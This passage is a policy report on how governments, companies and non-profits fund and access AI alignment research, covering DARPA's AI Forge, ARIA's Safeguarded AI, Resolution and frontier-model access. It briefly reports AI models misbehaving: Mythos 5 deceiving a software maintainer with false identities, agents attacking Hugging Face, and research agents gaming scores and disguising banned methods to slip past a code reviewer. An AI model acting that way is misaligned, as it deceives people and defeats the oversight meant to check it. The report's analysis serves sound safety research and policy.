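A military customer could be good for alignment research. An official who has to approve an AI system for a dangerous mission needs evidence that it will behave well, and can refuse approval without it. Few commercial buyers are so demanding. DARPA also assumes that a clever opponent is trying to make the system fail, which is a stricter test than ordinary use.

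The agenda contains much less on whose intentions an AI system should follow. DARPA mostly measures success by "operator intent". A model that did exactly what its operator wanted would meet this standard even if the operator wanted something illegal. None of the 15 challenges is about when a military system should refuse an order, although companies that train models for the public spend a lot of effort on refusals.

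DARPA has also settled at least one safety question in advance because of military needs. It holds that the operational benefits of systems that keep learning while in use outweigh the risks, and it asks researchers to make them secure. Such systems can adapt quickly to a changing battlefield, but an enemy can corrupt what they learn. They also pose an alignment problem, because a model that keeps learning may change after it has passed its tests. A civilian funder could have asked whether to build these systems for high-stakes work at all.

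The program's sponsors also say openly that they want AI to advance and spread faster. DARPA hypothesised in its launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), that the research could speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies. Erwin Gianchandani, an assistant director of NSF, went further in NSF's announcement, predicting that AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities". Better alignment methods can serve that goal, as British ministers have also argued. But a funder that mainly wants adoption has little reason to pay for research that might show a system shouldn't go into service.

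### How universities compete

AI Forge's grants are called Project Ventures. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information released with the first agenda, described several awards each year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. Universities had three weeks to describe their relevant research and facilities. They also had to say whether they could handle classified work and sign a contract within 30 days.

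DARPA overstated the case when it took the nearly 130 responses it received as proof of urgent nationwide demand, since replying committed a university to nothing. Still, the 129 participating institutions listed in GovSignals' *About AI Forge* include many of the country's best computer science departments, such as those at MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon.

A non-profit, Riverside Research, administers the competition. It announces each call to the members of the program's research forum, and universities reply with abstracts of up to five pages. The Governing Council, which DARPA leads and NSF co-leads, picks some teams to present at a Pitch Day and then chooses the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. After 12 months, each team demonstrates its results to the council.

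Marge's chart of the program shows the companies on a scientific advisory board and appears to give them a role in selecting projects as well as setting challenges. They are to supply credits for using their models, and in return they get early software, a share of the intellectual property, potential recruits, and DARPA's help with clearances for secure facilities. Company advisers can tell a university team that its idea has already failed, or that no developer could afford to use it. They might also favour research that helps their products. The council makes the final decision, but DARPA hasn't published rules on how it would handle such conflicts of interest.

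AI Forge's entry rules exclude many capable researchers. According to GovSignals, each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, on a single challenge. Carnegie Mellon, with dozens of people who could lead a project, gets the same single entry as a small regional university, so its administrators must choose among its researchers before any outside expert sees the ideas. AI Forge can receive at most about 130 applications per cycle unless more universities join, while the Alignment Project received more than 800.

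Only American universities and military academies can apply, which excludes national laboratories and the non-profits where many alignment specialists work. The lead researcher and any co-leads must be US citizens or permanent residents. In its original notice, DARPA expected to apply the same rule to other key researchers, but the later guidance lets a foreign scientist on a work visa serve as a technical lead, subject to approval. This was a useful concession because alignment research draws heavily on foreign students and postdocs.

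Other terms benefit the wider public. The work must count as fundamental research, which researchers can normally publish, and GovSignals says that projects should release their results under permissive open-source licences. Rival or foreign companies could then use the results for free. These terms are generous for a defence agency whose stated aim is American dominance in AI.

The one-year limit suits engineering better than theory. A team could build and test a monitoring tool in 12 months, but a mathematician who needs half a year to learn the subject would have little to demonstrate. Lead researchers must spend at least 20 percent of their time on the project. Teams that don't win can apply again, since GovSignals expects a new call about every six months.

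### No announced awards

GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* reports that the first cycle had closed by late August 2026. At that time, the platform's own count showed no active projects or published results. The page for the second cycle gave October 23 as the release date for a new schedule but listed no winners from the first. As of early December, neither DARPA nor NSF appears to have announced an award. The council may have chosen teams whose contracts aren't yet final, but no research is available to assess.

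The agencies also have not published a total budget. Each project in the first cycle was capped at $1.5 million, including overheads but not computing costs. If "several" awards a year means five to ten, the program would spend roughly $7.5–15 million a year at that cap. The Alignment Project has £27 million (about $35 million), but that covers projects lasting up to two years.

Both sums are small by the standards of American science. NSF says it spends more than $700 million a year on AI. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, at about $10 million a year, was about 1.4 percent of that, and AI Forge would be 1–2 percent even if NSF paid for all of it. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is much larger than either program. It supported 297 projects in its first year, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).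 Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) reported that one October announcement included $159 million for 12 larger projects, an average of about $13 million each, which is nearly nine times the AI Forge cap.

Relying on an old agency such as NSF also exposes alignment research to cuts in the agency's wider budget. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Trump administration proposed cutting NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion while largely protecting AI. Congress refused and provided about $8.75 billion. Protecting AI funding would not have fully protected alignment research, which also needs mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists. Many of them depend on parts of NSF that would have lost most of their money.

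### CAISSI

The third agency behind AI Forge is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI centre at NIST. It worked with DARPA and NSF on the research agenda, but its main job is testing models. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that national security would no longer be an excuse for censorship and regulation. FedScoop reported that the centre would still evaluate the capabilities and weaknesses of AI systems and be industry's main contact in the government.

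The center took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an executive order of September 29, 2026. The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still using the old term in early December.

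The new vocabulary is a nuisance for alignment research. Researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but a federal call for research on "super intelligence" could now refer to either those systems or today's models. Some methods that work on today's models may fail on the far more capable systems.

The centre's funding limits it more than its name does. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), while AISI has £66 million a year, about nine times as much. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte considers that too little and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The House Science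 Committee approved the bill unanimously in June.

Even $100 million might do little for alignment research, since the centre would probably need most of it for testing. But the bill would give the centre a stronger legal basis and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

Britain's largest investment in this area is Safeguarded AI, a program run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which opened in 2023. ARIA set aside £59 million for it, more than twice the Alignment Project's total. The program's founding director, David Dalrymple, wanted AI systems to have the kind of quantitative safety guarantee that engineers expect of a bridge or a nuclear plant.

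Suppose that an AI system is to help balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. Under Dalrymple's plan, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. Engineers, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid that includes what they are unsure about.
2. They state precisely what must not happen, such as the grid's frequency leaving a safe range.
3. An AI system proposes a way to run the grid, along with a proof that the chance of breaking the rule stays below a set limit.
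4. A separate program, simple enough for people to trust, checks the proof. If the proof fails, nobody uses the proposal.

The AI that writes the proof doesn't have to be honest or well intentioned, because a false proof won't pass the check. In that respect Safeguarded AI is closer to AI control than to alignment research, although, like the Alignment Project, it aims for guarantees. ARIA funds Safeguarded AI and also helps fund the Alignment Project.

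The guarantee depends on how accurate the mathematical model is. Engineers can model a power grid fairly accurately because electricity obeys well-known laws, but they have no comparable equations for people. When Mythos 5 invented false identities to pressure a software maintainer, the harm lay in deceiving someone. It's hard to see how anyone would write a complete mathematical rule against deception. The method looks promising for power grids, factories and some software, but much less so for a general-purpose assistant.

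ARIA planned to spend £18 million on a new organisation that would develop the specialised AI needed to write models and proofs. It dropped that plan in late 2025 because general-purpose frontier models were improving quickly at mathematics. It shifted its emphasis to the tools that those frontier models would use, including languages for describing a system and its safety rules, and software for checking proofs.

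This was probably the right decision. A publicly funded team would have struggled to outdo the companies at training AI to do mathematics, while the companies have less reason to build shared tools for verification. The decision also shows an advantage of the DARPA model, which lets a program director abandon part of a plan before the grants run out. But Safeguarded AI now depends more heavily on models that ARIA doesn't control.

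### Other governments

Most other governments that fund AI safety do so through institutes whose main work is testing and advice. None of those below appears to publish a funding figure for alignment research alone, so the amounts in the table are for wider programs.

| Government | Main bodies | Published funding | Work closest to alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute; the research institute CIFAR | C$50 million over five years for the whole institute | Grants to university researchers through CIFAR; a contribution to the Alignment Project |
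| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million for the institute | A contribution to the Alignment Project; otherwise mainly testing and advice |
| European Union | Horizon Europe research program; European AI Office | No separate figure | University projects on trustworthy and explainable AI |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which hosts the national AI safety institute | S$50 million for the centre, announced in 2022 | Research on testing and on designing safer models |
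| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute; National Institute of Informatics | No separate figure | Research on the transparency and reliability of language models at the informatics institute |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute within ETRI, a state research institute | No separate figure | Research on evaluating and reducing risks, alongside testing |
| China | National Natural Science Foundation; state-backed laboratories such as Shanghai AI Laboratory | No national figure | Small grants for aligning language models; alignment and interpretability research at the laboratories |

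Canada comes closest to having a dedicated research program, but its budget is only C$10 million a year (C$50 million over five years) and also has to cover the institute's other work. Joining the Alignment Project makes sense for a country of Canada's size, because a small contribution gives it a stake in 60 projects without the cost of a separate review process.

The EU's position could change more than any other. EFAI, the research laboratory that seven European countries launched in December, will start with more than €1 billion. If it spent 5 percent of that on alignment, the €50 million would exceed the Alignment Project's entire budget.

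China's spending is the hardest to assess. Chinese public laboratories publish alignment research, and the country's scientists helped write the Singapore Consensus, so the lack of a published figure doesn't mean that the state spends nothing. But much of the Chinese work described as "safety" or "alignment" is about keeping a model's output within the government's rules on political content. A total that included this work would be a poor measure of what China spends on research into deceptive or uncontrollable systems, the problem that worries Bengio and Hinton.

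## The case for leaving the research to companies and private non-profits

Most public programs pay people who don't train frontier models. If one of these researchers finds a better alignment method, a company still has to adopt it. One alternative is to leave the research to the companies that train the models. Another is to rely on private non-profits, which can pursue ideas that companies neglect and don't need a minister's approval to spend money.

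### What only a developer can do

Most alignment methods change the way a developer trains a model. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, said in an August 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the companies try to give a model a good character, use models to help supervise their own training, and watch closely for bad behaviour. All of this happens inside the companies' own systems, so a professor with a grant can suggest a change to the training of a frontier model but can't make one. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* also says that many of its safety goals need large efforts across the whole company.

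According to Irving's *Reflections on AISI*, work that needs reinforcement learning at full scale or full white-box access to the most capable models goes most smoothly inside a company. Anthropic has said since 2023 that the need to do safety research on frontier models is a major reason it exists.

Companies are also well placed to see failures first, because they use new models before anyone else does. This advantage has limits, since AISI caught Mythos 5 deceiving a software maintainer.

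The companies can also use their newest models for alignment research. If AI can do much of this work, whoever has the best unreleased model has a head start. An experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of how much of it AI could do.

### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten problems that researchers can already measure with public tests. The problems included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For each problem, they picked a small open-weight model with two to seven billion parameters.

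Five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and proposed a training method in a short paper before seeing any results. It trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents shared their results and tried again. The rules barred them from using the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model, and another copy of Claude checked their code for violations.

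The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If training raised a model's rate of honest answers from 60 percent to 80 percent, the method closed half the gap to 100 percent. The team combined three to five tests for each problem with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every test to score above zero overall. They also rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

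For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the team then tested it on the same models. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

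The contest favoured the agents. The researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and then improve them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the tests and refine the most promising methods agents find.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but some tried to disguise a banned method to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating.

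More seriously, the agents need a test to improve against. They can't work this way on a failure that nobody has noticed, or on a model that hides its aims well enough to pass every test. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each attempt much slower. The team also didn't check whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

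A smaller trial used a model that only Anthropic had. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten problems, against 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten problems.

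This trial supports the companies' case better than the main experiment does, because nobody outside Anthropic could have tried the method on an unfinished Claude without the company's help. A university could repeat the main experiment, because the small models' weights and the team's code are public. Running five agents for 48 hours at the reported $4 an hour each would cost about $960, plus the cost of the chips.

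### Resolution's objection to company research

In June 2026 Irving and other members of AISI's alignment team founded Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. The founders include Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, who ran strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. They want Resolution, which they first called Sequent, to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley, California.

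Resolution thinks company research relies too heavily on experiments with current models. Companies try a method, keep it if it works and repair failures as they find them. This can produce useful methods without showing when they will stop working. Before anyone trains a system far more capable than people, Resolution wants reasons to expect that the system will be safe.

Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example from his time at DeepMind. Around 2022 his team had trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they also trained it to write poetry, the good behaviour didn't carry over, and it readily wrote racist poems.

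His other example comes from the board game Go. A program that trains only against a weak opponent learns tricks that work on that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. Irving worries that a highly capable model trained on human judgments could likewise learn to exploit the judges' mistakes.

A company researcher could reply that better models carry lessons over more reliably than Sparrow did. Irving accepts that this may be true but doesn't want to depend on it. He thinks companies trust experiments because experiments have worked well for them, and he admits that the companies may be right. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He thinks Anthropic looks very good if its current approaches can solve the alignment problem, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problem is much harder.

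Resolution also thinks that safety research at the companies "has collapsed into too few total bets". Someone who joins a company to try an unusual idea may end up working on urgent problems with the next model. Irving once believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside a company, but he now calls that a mistake. He attributes the companies' narrow range of approaches partly to groupthink.

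The companies differ in some ways. According to Irving, Anthropic explains good behaviour to its models in general terms and sets only a few hard rules, while OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more weight on deferring to people. The claim that the companies are all alike is more convincing about theory, which Irving says they hardly do at all.

Resolution plans to pursue several theories alongside experiments and use AI agents heavily in both. Theory may be easier to automate because proofs give agents a clear way to check their work. But a proof about a simplified model can't show how a real model will behave, and people still have to decide which theorems are worth proving. The founders aren't confident that automation will succeed in time.

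### Leaving government, staying independent

Irving says he left AISI for family reasons. He told 80,000 Hours that moving back to the United States was better for his partner. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls the institute his favourite job so far and says his reasons for joining it still hold. He planned to stay on as an adviser and encouraged other senior researchers to apply for his job.

Resolution's launch post argues for independence from companies, not from government. The founders concede that joining a company would have made it easier to get models and see how they are trained. They decided against it partly to avoid being drawn into the company's usual research, and partly because "we might need to yell". If they find only evidence that alignment is very hard, they expect they could say so more loudly from outside. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed that independence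 in *Import AI 461* and said it would let such groups raise the alarm about dangerous work at frontier companies.

In July 2026 Resolution announced a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much compute Resolution needs. The firm part alone is about three times the Alignment Project's budget. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the grant the organisation's largest for technical AI safety so far (Pirate Wires, 2026). The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

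The money will pay for researchers, AI agents and small to medium-sized experiments, but not large training runs. A small part will go to other groups. Resolution expects to hire mainly experienced researchers and admits this could worsen the shortage of them elsewhere. It doesn't plan to train people who still need close supervision. The Alignment Project tried to bring new people into the field, so Resolution can't fully replace it.

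### Safety work in a race

A company that pays for alignment research can also cut it. OpenAI disbanded its team working on AI more capable than people, and Anthropic removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it couldn't control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from former employees. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton argues that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, considered its safety work sincere but said that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

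*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that important staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported the warning, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) quotes Hubinger as saying that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". These are informed opinions, but they don't show how much any company spends on safety or how much it would spend without rivals.

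Yoshua Bengio went further in an open letter to AI researchers on October 8, 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He acknowledged that company staff have far more information and resources than the public, and said he wasn't judging those who stayed. But he argued that their safety work wasn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of releasing the next model. He also rejected the claim that one company must win because its rivals, or China, would be less responsible. Two weeks earlier, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he had said the companies admit to catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions.

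The danger is that if the most careful people leave the companies, less careful people will train the models. Irving thinks many safety researchers should still move to governments or non-profits, because the companies already have so many that one more adds relatively little. He says the result would probably be bad if they all left at once. His argument works well for someone whose colleagues would continue the same project, but less well for a specialist whose work directly shapes the training of a frontier model.

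Bengio and Irving both lead non-profits that want to hire such people, so their advice also serves their own organisations.

### Who pays the non-profits

Non-profits have no shareholders, but they can depend on very few donors. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder so far. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that most of the $7 billion Coefficient has given away came from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Voters have no say in what the couple funds, whereas they can remove a government that neglects alignment research.

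Berger told Smith that philanthropy suits causes that have a strong ethical case but no voter majority or market behind them. AI safety was such a cause ten years ago, when governments showed little interest. Redwood Research, a non-profit, helped investigate a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the developer platform Hugging Face. Berger says Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without donations.

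The number of donors may soon grow. Smith reports an estimate that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new charitable assets, perhaps enough for $40 billion in grants a year. Only part of that would go to AI safety, and the donors' fortunes would come from the companies that non-profits may need to criticise. Resolution hopes to raise more money from a mixture of sources, and it has pointed to the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock-market listing as possible funding for the field.

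Coefficient is a favourite of Anthropic executives, although Berger denies that it is "the Anthropic Foundation". Staff also move between the two. Joe Carlsmith, for example, left the funder in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's models (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025). This does not prove that Anthropic influences Coefficient's grants, but a non-profit that wants to be free to criticise the company would be safer with other funders too.

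Governments can be major funders of alignment research without running it themselves. Bengio wrote in October that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, his non-profit.

### Advice that companies can ignore

Neither Resolution nor Anthropic can make a rival company use a safer training method. Irving thinks the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't. If an honest model took five times as long to train as one that only seemed honest, a company in a close race would have a strong reason to choose the second, even if a non-profit had published the evidence against it.

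Non-profits also have less influence with governments than a public institute. Irving found that other governments listened more readily when AISI presented its own research together with work by non-profits such as METR than when the non-profits approached them alone. They also rely on companies for access to the newest models, and Resolution expects to need strong security to get that access.

Benton warns that companies could break competition law by agreeing to slow down together. A government could permit such an agreement or impose the same limits on everyone, which philanthropy cannot do.

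### Making the companies pay

A middle option is to leave the research in the companies but have the state require or subsidise more of it. Proposals differ mainly in how they set the amount. Bengio and colleagues called on companies to give at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Bengio later said companies should invest as much in safety research as in improving performance, according to TechRadar's *'AI Godfather' sounds the alarm on autonomous AI*. The AI Futures Project wants a minimum share of compute set aside for the research.

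In Gan's model, an imaginary company uses 50 percent of its compute to improve its models and 5 percent for safety. If it kept the same total for research, a one-third rule would raise the safety share to about 18 percent, and an equal split would raise it to 27.5 percent.

A legal minimum would partly address Benton's complaint, since a company that spent more on safety would know that its domestic rivals had to do the same. It would also fund work by researchers who already have frontier models. Foreign rivals could still gain an advantage unless their governments adopted a similar rule.

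The main difficulty with a quota is deciding what counts toward it. Anthropic's roadmap covers security, safeguards against misuse and policy as well as alignment. Under a broad quota for "safety", a company could count protecting its models from theft, which it would want to do anyway. A quota for alignment alone would be harder to evade, but inspectors would still have to tell safety research from capability research, which Gan describes as difficult.

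Spending is also a poor measure of success, as Anthropic's trial with 2,400 training examples suggests. A regulator could instead require good results on alignment tests. But Chen and colleagues found agents that improved a model against only one test didn't produce a method that worked more widely. The regulator would have to use several tests, keep some secret and replace them as models changed. It would need its own skilled alignment researchers to do this, even if companies did most of the research.

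Subsidies avoid the need for a quota. A tax credit for alignment research would lower its cost, though the public would also pay for projects that companies had already planned. Bengio and colleagues suggested an advance market commitment, which would pay only for success. Like a prize, however, it would suit specific advances better than a complete solution. Trout's compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to fund research, because they would have to pay for accidents.

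Irving suggests that governments could also press companies to pause for at least a few months shortly before training a very dangerous model, and to move people and compute to safety work. He thinks a company might then accept an alignment method that made its work two to ten times slower. The pause would put more effort into safety when the danger was greatest, but a few months might be too short for research that hadn't already begun.

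Benton would first have companies report dangerous incidents and progress toward AI that improves itself. He also wants them to meet minimum safety standards and let independent assessors check their compliance. His list doesn't include a spending requirement, but lawmakers could require companies to report their safety budgets too. Without those figures, lawmakers would have to guess how much safety spending to require.

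## Whether public programs can get access to frontier models

Frontier models belong to the companies that train them, so a public program needs permission to study one. Ho and colleagues saw this as a weakness in their own plan for an AI Safety Project, which would depend on models that companies might refuse to share. The problem is serious for some kinds of alignment research and irrelevant to others. A researcher may need only a paid account to test whether a chatbot flatters its users, but may need copies of the model saved during training to find out how it came to do so.

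### Levels of access

| Access | What a researcher can do | Alignment research it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send inputs and read outputs, subject to the developer's filters | Measuring everyday faults such as flattery or made-up facts |
| Interface without safeguards | The same, with refusals and filters removed | Looking for deception or sabotage in dangerous tasks, as in AISI's hacking tests |
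| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples or rewards | Trying out new alignment methods; deliberately creating a misaligned model to study |
| Internal activations | Read and change the numbers a model computes as it processes a text | Most interpretability research |
| Weights | Run, copy and alter the model without the developer's help | All of the above, in experiments that others can repeat |
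| Training data and checkpoints | See what the model learned from, and test copies saved at different stages | Finding out when and why a fault appeared |

Developers don't always grant access in this order. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without showing them its internals, and many developers publish a model's weights but keep the training data secret.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, described what outside auditors miss when they can only query a model and see its outputs. Their tests can reveal a failure by finding an input that triggers it, but without further assumptions no number of tests can rule out other failures. An auditor who can see the model's internals can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, instead of guessing. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can also bring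 back harmful abilities that safety training had only hidden.

One of their examples is a model that might change its answers to suit a user's politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations in which the model did or didn't do this. An auditor with access to the activations can train a simple program to predict from them whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the program fails, the model probably isn't using that information. Success is less informative, since a model's activations could encode a user's politics without affecting its answers.

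Some specialists thought Casper and colleagues undervalued black-box work. *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a practising auditor, dismissed their paper as academics writing about something that mostly happens outside universities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit but points out that it works on any kind of model and shows how the system would behave in practice. These are fair points about audits. But after an auditor has finished the job by showing that a model lies, an alignment researcher still has to find out why and try a remedy.

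*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examined how researchers had accessed models in 66 AI safety papers. Of the 19 on alignment, 11 studied models built by the researchers' own organisation and eight studied open models. About three quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning, which helps explain why none relied on a developer's interface. Only one of the 18 academic papers used a model built by the researchers' own institution. The sample began with papers from five AI organisations and added papers that cited them, so it probably overstates the companies' share of the field.

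Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all based mainly at universities, said access often decided which projects they pursued. Eight complained that developers disclosed too little about their models. One researcher had attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback in a published study, then learned that the model had received no such training.

One proposal was a special interface for trusted researchers. It would let them fine-tune models, see the probability a model assigned to each possible next word, and use families of models that differed in only one respect, such as size. It would also keep old versions of a model available so that researchers could finish a project after the company had released a newer one.

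### What has changed since then

Some outside testers now get more than the public interface. A comment on *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, says that OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards to evaluate before release. Another comment says that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects evaluators to have versions with minimal safeguards.

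Other researchers have lost access because filters against hacking and dangerous AI research also block safety work. In the comments, several researchers disagreed with the post's prediction that this would be a minor problem. One who works on AI control called the hacking filters a "huge issue", including on Claude Opus 4.8. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had no access to a version of Anthropic's Fable without the filters on AI research.

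A bigger change is that, as of late June 2026, companies no longer sold their most powerful models to the general public at any price, according to the post. The post gave about a 10 percent chance that the current generation would be the last on general sale, and predicted that public models would lag three to six months behind the best internal ones.

Access matters more now that researchers use AI models as assistants as well as studying them. For assistance, researchers need the most capable model possible but don't need access to its internals. The post argues that equal access to the best models might help outside safety groups more than a tenfold increase in staff. This forecast depends on AI soon doing most of the research.

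### Voluntary agreements

AISI and its American counterpart, called CAISI until autumn 2026, both test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with companies. The American centre announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. Companies can supply models with reduced safeguards for testing.

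The new agreements cover testing before release and "targeted research", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The stated purpose of that research is to assess capabilities and improve security, so it might not include alignment work.

AISI has used its access for alignment research as well as testing. It has looked for sabotage by Anthropic models and investigated the attacks by Mythos 5. The main experiments on Mythos 5 required access to a model that few people outside Anthropic could use, though not to its internals.

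A company can end such an agreement or leave out a particular model. The US government can also press a company not to share a model, or forbid it from doing so. The US government's testing arrangements are voluntary too. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had completed a framework on August 3 but had not published the document, the measures it would use or a starting date.

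### Who could test Claude Mythos

Governments have had uneven access to Anthropic's Mythos models. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations because it was so good at hacking. In AISI's tests before that rollout, it was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Britain's government was then the only one outside the United States known to have access to Mythos, according to *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*. The Pentagon and major American banks also had the model, but the EU didn't, according to TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5*. Germany's cybersecurity agency learned how the model worked by talking to Anthropic but couldn't test it, The Decoder reported. The Dutch agency said that without technical details, it couldn't easily verify the effect of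 the flaws Mythos had found, according to Gizmodo.

In May the European Commission sent officials to San Francisco to ask Anthropic to give European companies access to its Mythos model. US officials had recently blocked wider distribution on security grounds, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*.

In June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards, the US government intervened again and ordered both models offline worldwide. It cited a claimed jailbreak (a way around the safeguards), according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate* (2026). Later that month, it allowed more than 100 companies and institutions to use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

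AISI was testing Mythos 5 by July. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing it on September 10 after months of talks, although CEPS had listed ENISA in June among the organisations with access to Mythos. ENISA didn't receive Anthropic's newer model, Mythos 5.1. AISI didn't get that model before its release on September 1, though comparable American organisations did, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Financial Times reported that no company had previously withheld a major model from AISI before launch. Anthropic gave no public explanation.

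Later in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

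The Trump administration had dropped the request by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026).

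Miles Brundage called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. When a company withholds a model from AISI, fewer people look for faults before release. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute predicted more such cases and called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than another two years "unserious".

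A few weeks' delay in getting access to a model harms testing more than alignment research, because testers want to find faults before customers do. Researchers studying why models deceive people can usually wait. But waiting doesn't help with a model like Mythos 5.1, which remains limited to approved partners after release.

### Credits and brokers

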